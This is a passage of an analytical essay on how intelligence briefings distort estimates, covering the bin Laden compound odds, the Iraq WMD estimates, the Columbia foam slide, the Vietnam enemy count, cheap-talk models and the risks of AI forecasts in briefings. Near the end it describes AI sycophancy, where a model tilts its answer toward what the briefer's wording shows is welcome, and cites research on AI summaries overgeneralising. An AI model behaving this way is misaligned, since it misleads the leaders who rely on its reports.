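Numbers can confuse a leader too. In spring 2011 US officials were trying to decide whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In an account that Friedman and Zeckhauser draw on, the leader of the CIA team hunting him told Barack Obama that the probability was as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people put it at about 80%, and a few went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

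Friedman and Zeckhauser think he went too low. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the sensible estimate is their average, 69%. The lowest figure came from a "red team" whose job was to question the evidence, so it deserved less weight. Leaving it out gives 78%. They argue that for somebody who has to act now, a range always implies a single number. Analysts know much better than a president which of their colleagues to believe, so they should do the weighting and give him one figure.

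A single figure hides why people disagree. Morell said that everyone had seen the same intelligence and that they differed because of past experience. He had worked on the mistaken Iraq weapons assessments and had become wary of building on partial evidence. A president might reasonably want to know that, but a briefer could have told him in one sentence and still given him a combined estimate to start from. Bin Laden did turn out to be there, but a single case can't show whether 69% or 95% was the better estimate.

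Participants in the Abbottabad discussion also confused probability with confidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a foreign general might also give a 50% chance that he is disloyal, but with low confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. But in 2019 the National Intelligence University, which teaches intelligence staff, concluded that analysts and their readers were still confused, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

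Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to say how far an estimate might move as new information comes in, which they call its responsiveness. Suppose two teams both give a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound. One has run out of ways to learn more and expects its estimate to be between 60% and 80% in a month. The other thinks that within a month it has a 35% chance of proving that he is there, a 15% chance of proving that he isn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Its estimate today is still 70%, because 0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.70. Only the second team has given the president a strong reason to wait, but a summary could describe either team's estimate as "moderate confidence" and lose that difference.

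### How the Iraq estimate got shorter

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons was about 90 pages long. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but found no compelling case that he was pursuing an "integrated and comprehensive" effort to get them. It thought, correctly, that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The Energy Department's specialists also doubted that they were for centrifuges. INR's dissent appeared at the end of the key judgements, where anyone who read the whole summary would have found it.

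Shortening didn't always remove the dissent. Murray Waas reported in *National Journal* in 2006 that a one-page summary for George W. Bush included the two departments' view of the tubes. But the unclassified version that the CIA released a few days after the classified estimate did not mention INR. Its discussion of the tubes began "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons", then added that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Both statements were defensible, because INR believed Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but readers could not tell that one agency rejected the main judgement about the nuclear programme.

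The editors of the public version also removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess". The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised this in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence, because without those phrases the agencies' estimates read as facts. The National Intelligence University counts the classified version among several estimates of the period that stated confidence levels without explaining what those levels meant.

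In its 2005 report, the commission on weapons intelligence led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found the President's Daily Briefs "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate. It blamed attention-grabbing headlines and constant repetition, which gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. Headlines and repetition can make a brief more alarmist even without political pressure. In some cases, agencies sent leaders a report that pointed to weapons and never sent the later information that cast doubt on it. A short item about a new report will usually seem more urgent than one explaining that last month's report was weaker than it looked.

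### A computer model on a slide

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* shows how a briefing can omit the limits of a computer model. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing during launch. While the crew were in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage to the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. Crater was based on tests with small debris. The foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches in the test data the engineers cited.

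The engineers reported this, but on the last line of a crowded slide. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meaning that the model tended to overestimate damage. A manager then summarised the analysis aloud for the team running the mission, which decided that the foam strike did not endanger the crew. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

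The accident investigators, drawing on an analysis by the information designer Edward Tufte, thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. The slide was only one of many failures. Managers had also decided against getting pictures of the wing, and the fatal hole was in a panel on its front edge, not in the tiles. Even so, a caveat that a model is working far outside its tested range undermines every finding above it, and anyone who shortens a slide from the bottom will cut that caveat first.

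A similar caveat could apply to the AI system with a superhuman record of predicting whether armies massed at a border will cross it. If none of its test cases involved two nuclear powers and the next crisis does, a briefer who repeats the probability perfectly but leaves out that fact has made the same mistake.

### When a machine writes the summary

Software may soon do some of the summarising too. The CIA's planned AI co-workers, for example, would work on key judgements, where caveats are most likely to be lost.

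In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the evidence, such as a claim that a drug works when the original reported only a result about the patients in one trial. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in human-written ones. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the instructions asked for accuracy.

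Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an agency would get today. But in this test the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones, so an agency shouldn't assume that newer models have fixed the problem. It could check by having its own model summarise a hundred old assessments and asking analysts to count the missing caveats. Few human editors working overnight have time to compare the original with the leader's version, so the agency could also give both to a model and ask what has changed.

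### Would an AI's numbers survive?

In a conference poster, Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) reported the closest test of whether numbers stay accurate when retold. They had 204 people, in chains of four, pass on statements from official documents on subjects such as politics and public health. Distortion grew with each retelling when the probability was given only in words, but stayed about the same when the message included a number. Messages that started at 25% drifted towards the middle more than those that started at 75%, so a 30% invasion forecast may be especially prone to drift. The numbers also made people more willing to act, so a bad estimate might do more harm as a number than as a word.

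Numbers are relayed less accurately if people keep translating them into words and back. In *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains* (2024), Harris, Kau and Liefgreen had people turn words into numbers or numbers into words at each of five to seven stages. The probabilities rose along the chain, for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Harris and colleagues think this is because a message usually draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen. The same could easily occur in a government. The system gives 30%, the analyst writes "unlikely", a deputy minister asks for a figure, and the briefer, who has never seen the original, says "maybe 35 or 40%".

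So briefers should pass on the system's number unchanged, with or without a word such as "likely" beside it. In *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2021) accept that numbers have drawbacks but argue that training can reduce them, whereas the problems with words are built in.

The Brier score gives a rough measure of how much accuracy a bad translation loses. If the real chance of an event is *p* and the leader believes it is *q*, the leader's expected score is worse by (*p* − *q*)². If a leader hears "unlikely" and thinks of 10% when the chance is really 30%, the expected score is worse by 0.04. That is twice the gap between superforecasters and the best AI model in the October 2025 ForecastBench results, so one misunderstood word could cancel the benefit of a much better forecaster.

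The people in the chain also have their own sense of what a probability means, and it is often wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than if they had answered 50% to everything.

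The officials also leaned towards "yes". Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. This fits with what Harris and colleagues suggest about attention, and it means that a briefer's wording of a question can raise the estimate given in reply.

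These were quick answers to a survey, and finished analysis can be much more careful. Friedman cites a study that found underconfidence in 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts. Overconfidence also seems fairly easy to reduce. Some of the officials first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been, and they scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others.

Friedman advises treating a judgement that feels like 90% as closer to 60%, and discounting other people's advice in the same way. That is sensible with overconfident colleagues, but it could be a serious mistake with a well-calibrated AI system, whose 90% forecasts come true about nine times in ten. Marking those forecasts down to 60% would double their expected Brier score, a measure of forecast error, from 0.09 to 0.18. A leader who has learned to discount confident advisers will probably discount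 the system automatically too, unless the briefer can show how often its 90% forecasts on that kind of question have come true.

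## How do the interests of leaders and briefers bend a briefing?

People in the briefing chain often have a stake in the answer, though an editor who cuts a caveat to save space usually does not. A president may already have announced the policy that an estimate undermines, and the official who delivers it may be hoping for a promotion. Politicisation driven by such interests is harder to detect than an honest mistake because the people responsible have reason to hide it.

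### How pressure reaches analysts

The most direct way for a leader to bend a briefing is to order an agency to change its finding. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) says clear examples of this are hard to find, partly because a leader who gets caught faces a scandal. A leader takes less risk by appointing an agency chief who already agrees with the policy and letting that person choose the senior analysts.

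Analysts can come under indirect pressure without anyone giving an order or making an appointment. If reports that support the policy are praised and reports that cast doubt on it are sent back for another draft, ambitious analysts will learn to write supportive ones.

A leader can also get a slanted answer by asking a slanted question. If an official asks only for signs that a policy is working, the answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

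Analysts have political views, and some have slanted their work or leaked it to damage a policy they opposed. Leaders who suspect this may dismiss honest bad news as sabotage.

Pressure can look just like scrutiny from the outside. When Robert Gates ran CIA analysis in the 1980s, he edited drafts closely and sent many back. He said the work was sloppy, but some analysts believed only hawkish drafts would get past him. Brent Scowcroft often asked the president's briefer for evidence, which could have frightened a timid briefer or improved a careless one. Questioning welcome findings as hard as unwelcome ones suggests that a leader is scrutinizing the work fairly, but an analyst who sees only their own rejected drafts can't easily tell whether the leader does this.

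### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

Presidents can ignore intelligence, but Rovner argues that some risk a scandal to change it because they need it to persuade other people. The public assumes that intelligence agencies know secrets and are impartial, which makes their support unusually valuable. He expects leaders to politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and a domestic group, such as Congress or their own party, has the power to defeat it. Unless both conditions hold, ignoring the analysts is easier.

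Lyndon Johnson's handling of Vietnam is a good example of this. In 1964 his administration had avoided specific public commitments and few Americans were paying attention, so it could ignore the CIA at little political risk. By 1967 the administration had told the country that the United States was winning a war of attrition, and that the communists would soon reach a "crossover point" at which they lost fighters faster than they could replace them. Senators from both parties were turning against the war. The official count of enemy forces, called the order of battle, had become a public test of the president's strategy.

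The US military command in Saigon (MACV) put the enemy at just under 300,000. Several CIA analysts, most insistently Sam Adams, thought the true figure was 500,000 or more. Much of the gap came from a real disagreement about whom to count. An internal CIA paper accepted MACV's focus on combat troops, their support units and armed guerrillas as a reasonable way to measure the combat threat. But the CIA also wanted to count part-time village militia and political organisers, because they were part of the insurgency the United States had to defeat. Adams estimated that part-timers laid the booby traps that caused a fifth of American casualties.

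In August 1967 the two sides nearly settled the matter by listing the groups separately. MACV's figures totaled 431,000 and the CIA's totaled 491,000. Then MACV refused to accept any estimate that gave a number for the militia.

Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history published by the CIA, quotes the reasons officials gave each other. General Creighton Abrams, MACV's deputy commander, warned that the press would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from a higher figure. Robert Komer, who ran the programme to win over the countryside, objected that counting irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". George Carver, the CIA's chief negotiator, cabled from Saigon in September that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders" to stay below 300,000, but he gave in a few days later. Participants disagree about whether the CIA's director,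 Richard Helms, told him to. Helms remembered only that he had wanted to end the dispute and that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures they agreed on.

The final estimate, in November, put the enemy's regular troops and guerrillas at 208,000 at most. It acknowledged deep in the text that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger, but the CIA did not add the usual footnote of dissent. Rovner noticed that the estimate left the militia out of the enemy's strength but counted them in enemy losses, which made the communists look much closer to collapse. Officials used the estimate in a publicity campaign, and General William Westmoreland, who commanded MACV, told reporters that the enemy was certainly losing. Ten weeks later, in the Tet Offensive, communist forces attacked throughout South Vietnam.

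The political scientist James Wirtz doubts that this was politicisation. He argues that the CIA's method was poor and its figure largely wrong, that counting enemy troops was the military's job, and that an administration determined to rig the estimate would not have sat through months of conferences. Carver also defended the deal, because he thought the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet attacks showed that the lower figures had been roughly right.

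Wirtz may well be right about the method, since Adams had projected from a few provinces and some of his CIA colleagues thought his estimate was too high. But this can't explain why Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's own count, privately told the CIA that he shared its estimate of 500,000 and that his hands were tied. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the 300,000 ceiling in Saigon, later admitted that he hadn't believed it either. And the split estimate of August would have given the military's definition a fair hearing, if that was all the administration had wanted.

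Also that September, Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only the positive developments in the war. Carver's office refused, but another part of the agency wrote the list. Helms sent it with a covering note protesting that it was not a true picture of the war. According to Ford, Rostow removed the note and gave the president the list.

### Did anyone press the analysts on Iraq?

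No comparable set of cables has emerged for Iraq in 2002. Official inquiries and their critics agree on many of the facts but disagree on whether those facts amount to pressure.

Rovner's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (FPRI, 2011) argues that political pressure distorted prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Until mid-2002, American and British analysts suspected that Iraq had kept some banned weapons but were open about how little they knew. Then both governments began preparing the public for war, officials repeatedly asked the analysts the same questions, and the estimates grew more alarming without much new information. No earlier American estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons. The October 2002 estimate gave a range of 100 to 500 tons, with the upper figure based on the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq and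 found no revived weapons programme, neither country's analysts seriously reconsidered. Rovner thinks that publishing the estimates had made this harder, since revising them would have meant admitting error in public.

The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence in 2004 that officials had tried to pressure analysts to change their judgements. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* describes how this finding divided an otherwise unanimous committee. Republicans stressed that no analyst had reported being pressured, while Democrats thought there was ample evidence of intimidation. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, the Silberman–Robb commission reported in 2005 that the analysts "universally agreed" that political pressure had never made them alter a judgement. It added that they had worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism".

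Slate's *The Big Idea* objects that the commission counted only an explicit demand to change a view as politicisation. In a Carnegie Endowment (2004) statement, Jessica Mathews, then its president, pointed to senior officials' demands for raw intelligence and to the separate intelligence cell the Pentagon set up. She thought these departures from normal practice were hard to explain except as pressure. The commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received, as Media Matters (2006) noted.

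The analysts' testimony is good evidence that nobody gave a direct order, but much weaker evidence against indirect pressure, because someone who has gradually learned which conclusions are welcome may sincerely believe they followed the evidence. A shift in tone doesn't prove pressure either, and Rovner conceded in 2008 that it fits other explanations. After the inspectors left in 1998, analysts had to guess from Saddam Hussein's past behaviour, which made a hidden arsenal seem likely. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* also notes that Congress, not the White House, requested the October estimate.

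The jump from 100 to 500 tons is hard to explain by evidence alone, though analysts who had failed to prevent the September 2001 attacks might have assumed the worst even without pressure from the White House. Most likely, officials made their views clear, and analysts who already half shared those views stopped looking for reasons to doubt them.

The commission also complained that the president's daily reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their most important customer interested (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). This motive had nothing to do with the war. A briefer wants the president to keep reading, and a dramatic item will usually help more than a doubtful one.

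### Accusations from both sides

Since 2025, the Trump administration and its critics have each accused the other of politicising intelligence.

In March 2025 Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He argued that the gang was acting for Venezuela's government. In April the National Intelligence Council concluded that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang. The *New York Times* later reported emails in which Joe Kent, an aide to the then director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, asked for rewriting so that the document could not be used against her or the president. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

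Both of Rovner's conditions were met. Trump had publicly committed himself to a claim, and judges hearing challenges to the deportations had the power to block them.

In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, fired Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had initially assessed that American strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, whereas Trump had called the programme obliterated. The same month, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising intelligence, mishandling information or breaking professional standards. In The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet*, one of them, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, recalls learning of the revocation from a friend who had seen Gabbard's post on X. In *Clearance as Retribution*, Burgess calls the revocations political revenge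 and says that many of the 37 had worked on foreign interference in American elections.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* notes that all this happened without any change in the law. Presidents are entitled to advisers they trust, and a director who finds real bias should act on it. But whatever the motive for a dismissal, the remaining analysts learn from it, and *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that they are learning to keep quiet to keep their jobs.

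The administration has made its own case most fully at the CIA. On 20 February 2026 the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised for failing to meet professional standards and lacking political independence. According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed with its findings. Ratcliffe published redacted versions of three of the reports, which covered women's role in recruiting white violent extremists, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

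The retractions can be reasonably defended. Analysts' politics can influence which subjects they think deserve a report, and an agency that never corrects its old work is hard to trust. The published reports date from the presidencies of Obama, Trump and Biden, so the retractions weren't simply an attack on one predecessor. Publishing the reports also let outsiders form their own view.

But the president appoints the board, and Ratcliffe and Ellis serve in his administration. The announcement did not identify an error in any of the three reports, and an odd choice of subject is a different fault from a false conclusion. Outsiders can't examine the other 16 reports or tell whether the board looked equally hard for reports that favored the administration. An equally hard search would be the best evidence that the board was correcting bias rather than introducing its own.

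### How much can a biased adviser tell a leader?

Even without threats or dismissals, an adviser whose goals differ from the leader's has trouble being believed. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how much in 1982, with a model of what economists call cheap talk, in which the adviser knows the facts and can say anything without penalty. The leader can't check the adviser's claims but knows which way the adviser leans.

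Suppose a threat can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The leader wants a response that matches the threat, and the adviser always wants one 10 points stronger. For both, the harm from missing their target grows with the square of the miss. If the leader believed whatever exact number the adviser gave, the adviser would report 40 when the threat was 30. A leader who knew this would subtract 10, the adviser would start adding 20, and soon the leader could learn nothing from the numbers.

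Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says "low" for threats below 30 and "high" for anything above. The leader responds to the average threat in each range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the threat is exactly 30, the adviser wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from both, so either message serves the adviser equally well. The adviser prefers the response to "low" when the threat is below 30 and the response to "high" when it is above 30, and so gains nothing by lying.

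With more messages, the adviser has to be indifferent at every boundary, and this makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, with bias *b* and *N* messages, the extra widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. They have to fit on the scale, so *N* messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

A bias of 0.05 therefore allows three messages, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 is 0.6, while the same calculation for four messages gives 1.2. A bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or above, the leader learns nothing. The table converts these results to the 100-point scale and gives the leader's typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

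| Adviser's bias | Useful messages | Ranges they cover | Leader's typical error | Error if the adviser made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 | 12.6 | 5 |
| 10 points | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 | 17.6 | 10 |
| 25 points | none | – | 28.9 | 25 |

In each row, the leader would do better to let the biased adviser decide. In the middle row, the bias itself adds only 10 points of error, and the rest arises because the leader can't believe anything precise the adviser says. The ranges are narrower at the bottom of the scale, so an adviser known to be hawkish can be quite specific about small threats but not about large ones.

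Real briefers see the same leader every morning and have reputations to protect, which should make them more honest than the adviser in the model. Real leaders often misjudge how far their advisers' interests differ from their own, which could help or hurt. So the numbers are a guide to how quickly detail disappears as interests diverge, but they don't measure any actual briefing.

### Adding a go-between

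*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends this kind of model to a chain of people who each have their own interests. If everyone in the chain always responds to the same information in the same way, go-betweens can't improve on direct conversation, and their order makes no difference. Neither result holds if some people in the chain act partly at random. *Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) shows that, in that case, a go-between with the right bias can help the leader as much as the best neutral one.

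Suppose an agency wants a response 25 points stronger than the leader does, a gap that makes direct talk between them useless. The briefer wants a response 15 points weaker than the leader does. The agency reports threats below 20 as "low" and the rest as "high". The briefer always passes on "low", but changes one "high" in six to "low". The leader knows the briefer does this but not which messages were changed, and so responds with 30 to "low" and 60 to "high".

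Because "low" no longer means almost no threat, the leader responds to it more strongly, and the agency becomes willing to say "low" when that is true. The briefer has no reason to change course either. The average threat behind a "high" is 60, so the briefer prefers a response of 45, which is halfway between the leader's two possible responses. The leader's typical error falls from 28.9 points to 25.2.

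No agency should tell its briefers to falsify one report in six, and the arrangement works only if everyone knows everyone else's bias. But a briefer whose bias runs against the agency's can sometimes make the agency more candid, so a leader shouldn't automatically want a briefer who shares the agency's outlook.

With an AI system that has no stake in the decision, this advantage disappears, because the source has no bias for the briefer to offset and only the briefer's own bias remains. If the briefer wants a response 10 points stronger than the leader does, the leader can again learn only whether the estimate is "low" or "high", even if the system's estimate was accurate to the nearest point. The remedy is to make the briefer's claims checkable. If the leader's staff can see the system's recorded answer, the briefer can't safely change 30% to 40%, though they can still influence which answer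 is recorded.

### How to get the answer you want from an AI

The simplest way to bend a briefing is to reword the question. Given Rostow's request for positive developments only, a language model could produce the list in seconds. If the model added a warning that the list was one-sided, the briefer could delete it as easily as Rostow removed Helms's note. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to sacrifice accuracy to agree with its user, could slant the answer further if the briefer's wording showed which answer was welcome.

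Rerunning the same question until the system gives the desired answer is less visible. Suppose that a system's estimates of the chance of an invasion cluster around 30%, but one run in ten returns 45% or more. If the runs vary independently, an official who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one such estimate, and one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance. The official can then truthfully tell the president that the system estimated at least 45%, and the president could detect the selection only by learning how many times the official ran the question.

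An agency that buys from several suppliers, as the CIA wants to, can also choose among models. If four models gave estimates as far apart as those Barack Obama heard about Osama bin Laden's compound, a briefer could steer the decision by reporting only one of them, even if they reported it accurately. A briefer who disliked the system's answer could also withhold it, and the leader would not know that the analysis had been run.

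Agencies can influence every answer at once through the standing instructions they give a model. Whoever tells the CIA's planned AI co-workers how to check drafts will have to define bias, and after February's retractions they might decide that certain subjects are suspect. An analyst whose draft came back with objections would find that decision harder to argue with when it came from software instead of a supervisor, and would be more likely to mistake it for a neutral rule.

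Several of these methods are well documented with human analysts, as in Rostow's request, the missing note and MACV's ceiling. There seems to be no public case of an official selecting among AI runs or models, or writing a government model's instructions, to suit a policy. The argument that officials might do so rests on how easy it would be and on what people have done with human analysts.

AI would also reduce the number of people who had to cooperate to bend a briefing. Holding the Vietnam count down took months and the cooperation of dozens of officers and analysts, some of whom later talked about it. Westmoreland sued CBS over a 1982 documentary about the dispute, and the trial released a huge amount of information, according to a Clemson University bibliography of the war. One person with access to a model could do something similar in an afternoon. But a complete log of questions and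 answers would be better evidence than an officer's memory, if the agency kept it and somebody outside the briefer's office could read it.

### The briefer's wish to stay needed

Briefers also have an interest in keeping their jobs. A leader who comes to believe that the AI's answers need no explanation has less reason to keep a briefer.

Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, studied this in two regional planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, an AI-powered simulation that predicts how a policy will affect housing, traffic and land prices 20 years ahead. The research drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation.

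Ocean's planners showed the public detailed three-dimensional scenes, stressed how sophisticated the technology was, and talked about what would happen. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail, and treated the simulation as one tool among several. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) recounts that Ocean's audiences began to treat the predictions as reality and lost interest in the planners' advice, while people at Mountain kept relying on the planners to interpret the results.

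Mountain's caution was sensible, since nobody can know what a particular street will look like in 20 years, and UrbanSim made speculative results look as polished as reliable ones. But the researchers studied whether experts kept their authority, not whether the predictions came true or the plans turned out better. They also studied only two organisations, so other differences between the two could explain part of the result.

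The study is still the best evidence available of how people present AI predictions to decision makers when their own standing is at stake. It suggests that briefers have a selfish reason to stress uncertainty, which is often the right thing to do. Stressing the uncertainty of a vague 20-year projection serves both the leader and the briefer, but doing the same for a forecast from a system with a long and accurate record on that kind of question would protect the briefer's position and leave the leader worse informed. One of Mountain's modellers told the researchers "I give them what they want" when explaining why he spared busy local politicians the technical details.

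## How does a claim lose its source or gain authority it has not earned?

A leader who knows that a briefer has a stake in an answer can allow for it only if the leader also knows whose answer it is. Laundering hides the answer's source. A briefer can present an AI system's conclusion as the considered view of human analysts, or an official can present their own preference as the AI system's conclusion.

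When a briefer hides the AI system's role in an analysis, the leader asks which analysts disagreed instead of how accurate the system has been. Hiding its role also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the agency discovers in June that the system has been misreading one type of satellite report since March, it can't tell which briefings to withdraw unless they mention the system.

Using an AI system to hide an official's role is closer to what philosophers call agency laundering. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, defines this as obscuring your moral responsibility by having a technology or process act for you, and letting it stop others from demanding an account when things go wrong. Its cases include the algorithmic evaluation of schoolteachers and risk scores in criminal sentencing. In government, a defence minister's staff might rerun a forecasting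 system until it gives a 60% chance of war. The minister then tells parliament that war is likely according to AI, and blames the system when no war comes.

Rubel and colleagues distinguish this from a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to be to blame. Sometimes nobody is to blame, because about three in ten events that a well-tested system gives a 30% chance should happen, and an invasion may be one of them. But whoever wrote the question and instructions is still answerable for the wording, whoever picked one run out of 20 for that choice, the briefer for having called the system reliable on that kind of question, and the leader for the decision.

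### The prime minister's foreword

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees intelligence judgements for ministers, accepted ownership of it. In his foreword, Tony Blair, the prime minister, said he believed intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still making chemical and biological weapons and trying to develop nuclear ones.

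In the volume of its report that opens with *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* (2016), Sir John Chilcot's public inquiry into the war compared the foreword with the committee's judgements and concluded that the intelligence had established neither claim beyond doubt. The committee had judged that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological *agents*, the toxic substances, which is not the same as producing weapons. Blair also called Iraq "a current and serious threat to the UK national interest", but according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*, the committee had assessed that Iraq's capabilities and intentions extended only to the regional balance of power and challenges at home.

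The foreword and the committee's judgements appeared in one document, and Chilcot thought Parliament and the public were unlikely to have distinguished between them, although a careful reader could have noticed that "I believe" marked a personal view. Chilcot did not question that Blair believed what he wrote, and found no evidence that Downing Street had improperly influenced the dossier's text. The committee could have objected, because Downing Street had asked for its views on the foreword through its chairman, John Scarlett. Chilcot agreed with Lord Butler's earlier review that it was a mistake not to see the risk of combining an intelligence assessment with the case for a policy.

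Officials had been tempted to make the evidence look stronger since the spring. In March 2002 defence intelligence staff lowered their estimate of the chemical weapons ingredients that Iraq had not accounted for, from 4,000 tonnes to 3,000. Ministers had already used the higher figure in public. A Foreign Office official, Tim Dowse, suggested switching from tonnes to the number of warheads the chemicals could fill. He admitted that this would not "hoodwink a real expert", but thought it would have more impact on everyone else. In April a Foreign Office press officer complained that the drafters kept emphasising "what they do not know", and wanted them to cut any doubts that were "unnecessary and unhelpful". But in May the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, gave Parliament the lower tonnage figures and asked for the answer to point out the correction.

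After September, the government judged Iraq partly against the dossier. When Iraq denied having the weapons, officials took the denial as more evidence of concealment. A government could repeat this mistake by publishing an AI forecast under a minister's foreword. Readers would assume the minister's conclusions were as accurate as the system's own forecasts had been.

### One informant, a hundred reports

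Readers of the dossier at least knew which institutions backed it. In the United States, Secretary of State Colin Powell heard a claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories, but he was not told of the doubts about the man it came from.

An Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, began talking to a foreign intelligence service around the start of 2000. The service would not let the Americans question him, but it passed on what he said to a branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had sent out almost 100 reports of it by September 2001. The branch saw itself as a "conduit" and did not try to vet him, because it thought that was the analysts' job. The analysts could check only whether his story was technically plausible and fitted other reporting. His story passed both checks, but a
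competent liar with an engineering degree could have passed them too.

Agencies stated the claim that Iraq had mobile factories with more certainty as they repeated it. In December 2000 an American intelligence report attributed it to a single source and warned that the agencies could not confirm it. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told senators "we know" that Iraq had the factories. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate credited several sources, but all except the original source had supplied only one report each. One of these additional sources was connected to an Iraqi exile group. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but had not recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

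The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". The word apparently meant that his descriptions were technically plausible, but most readers would think someone had found him trustworthy. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that he even influenced assessments of subjects he claimed no inside knowledge of.

There had been warnings about Curveball. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had claimed he spoke none. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool them. In autumn 2002 a representative of the service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big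 deal", because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". The vague sourcing had misled people inside the CIA as well as the readers of its reports.

That December a CIA officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. In the memo summarising the meeting, the doubts came after an opening statement that the agencies had judged him credible following "an exhaustive review". On 5 February 2003 Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, he held up a vial of powder and said that the same amount of a biological weapon could kill thousands. Nobody had told him about the doubts. The division chief says he warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, before the speech, but both deny it. The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball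 became milder as it rose through the CIA and as people wrote it down.

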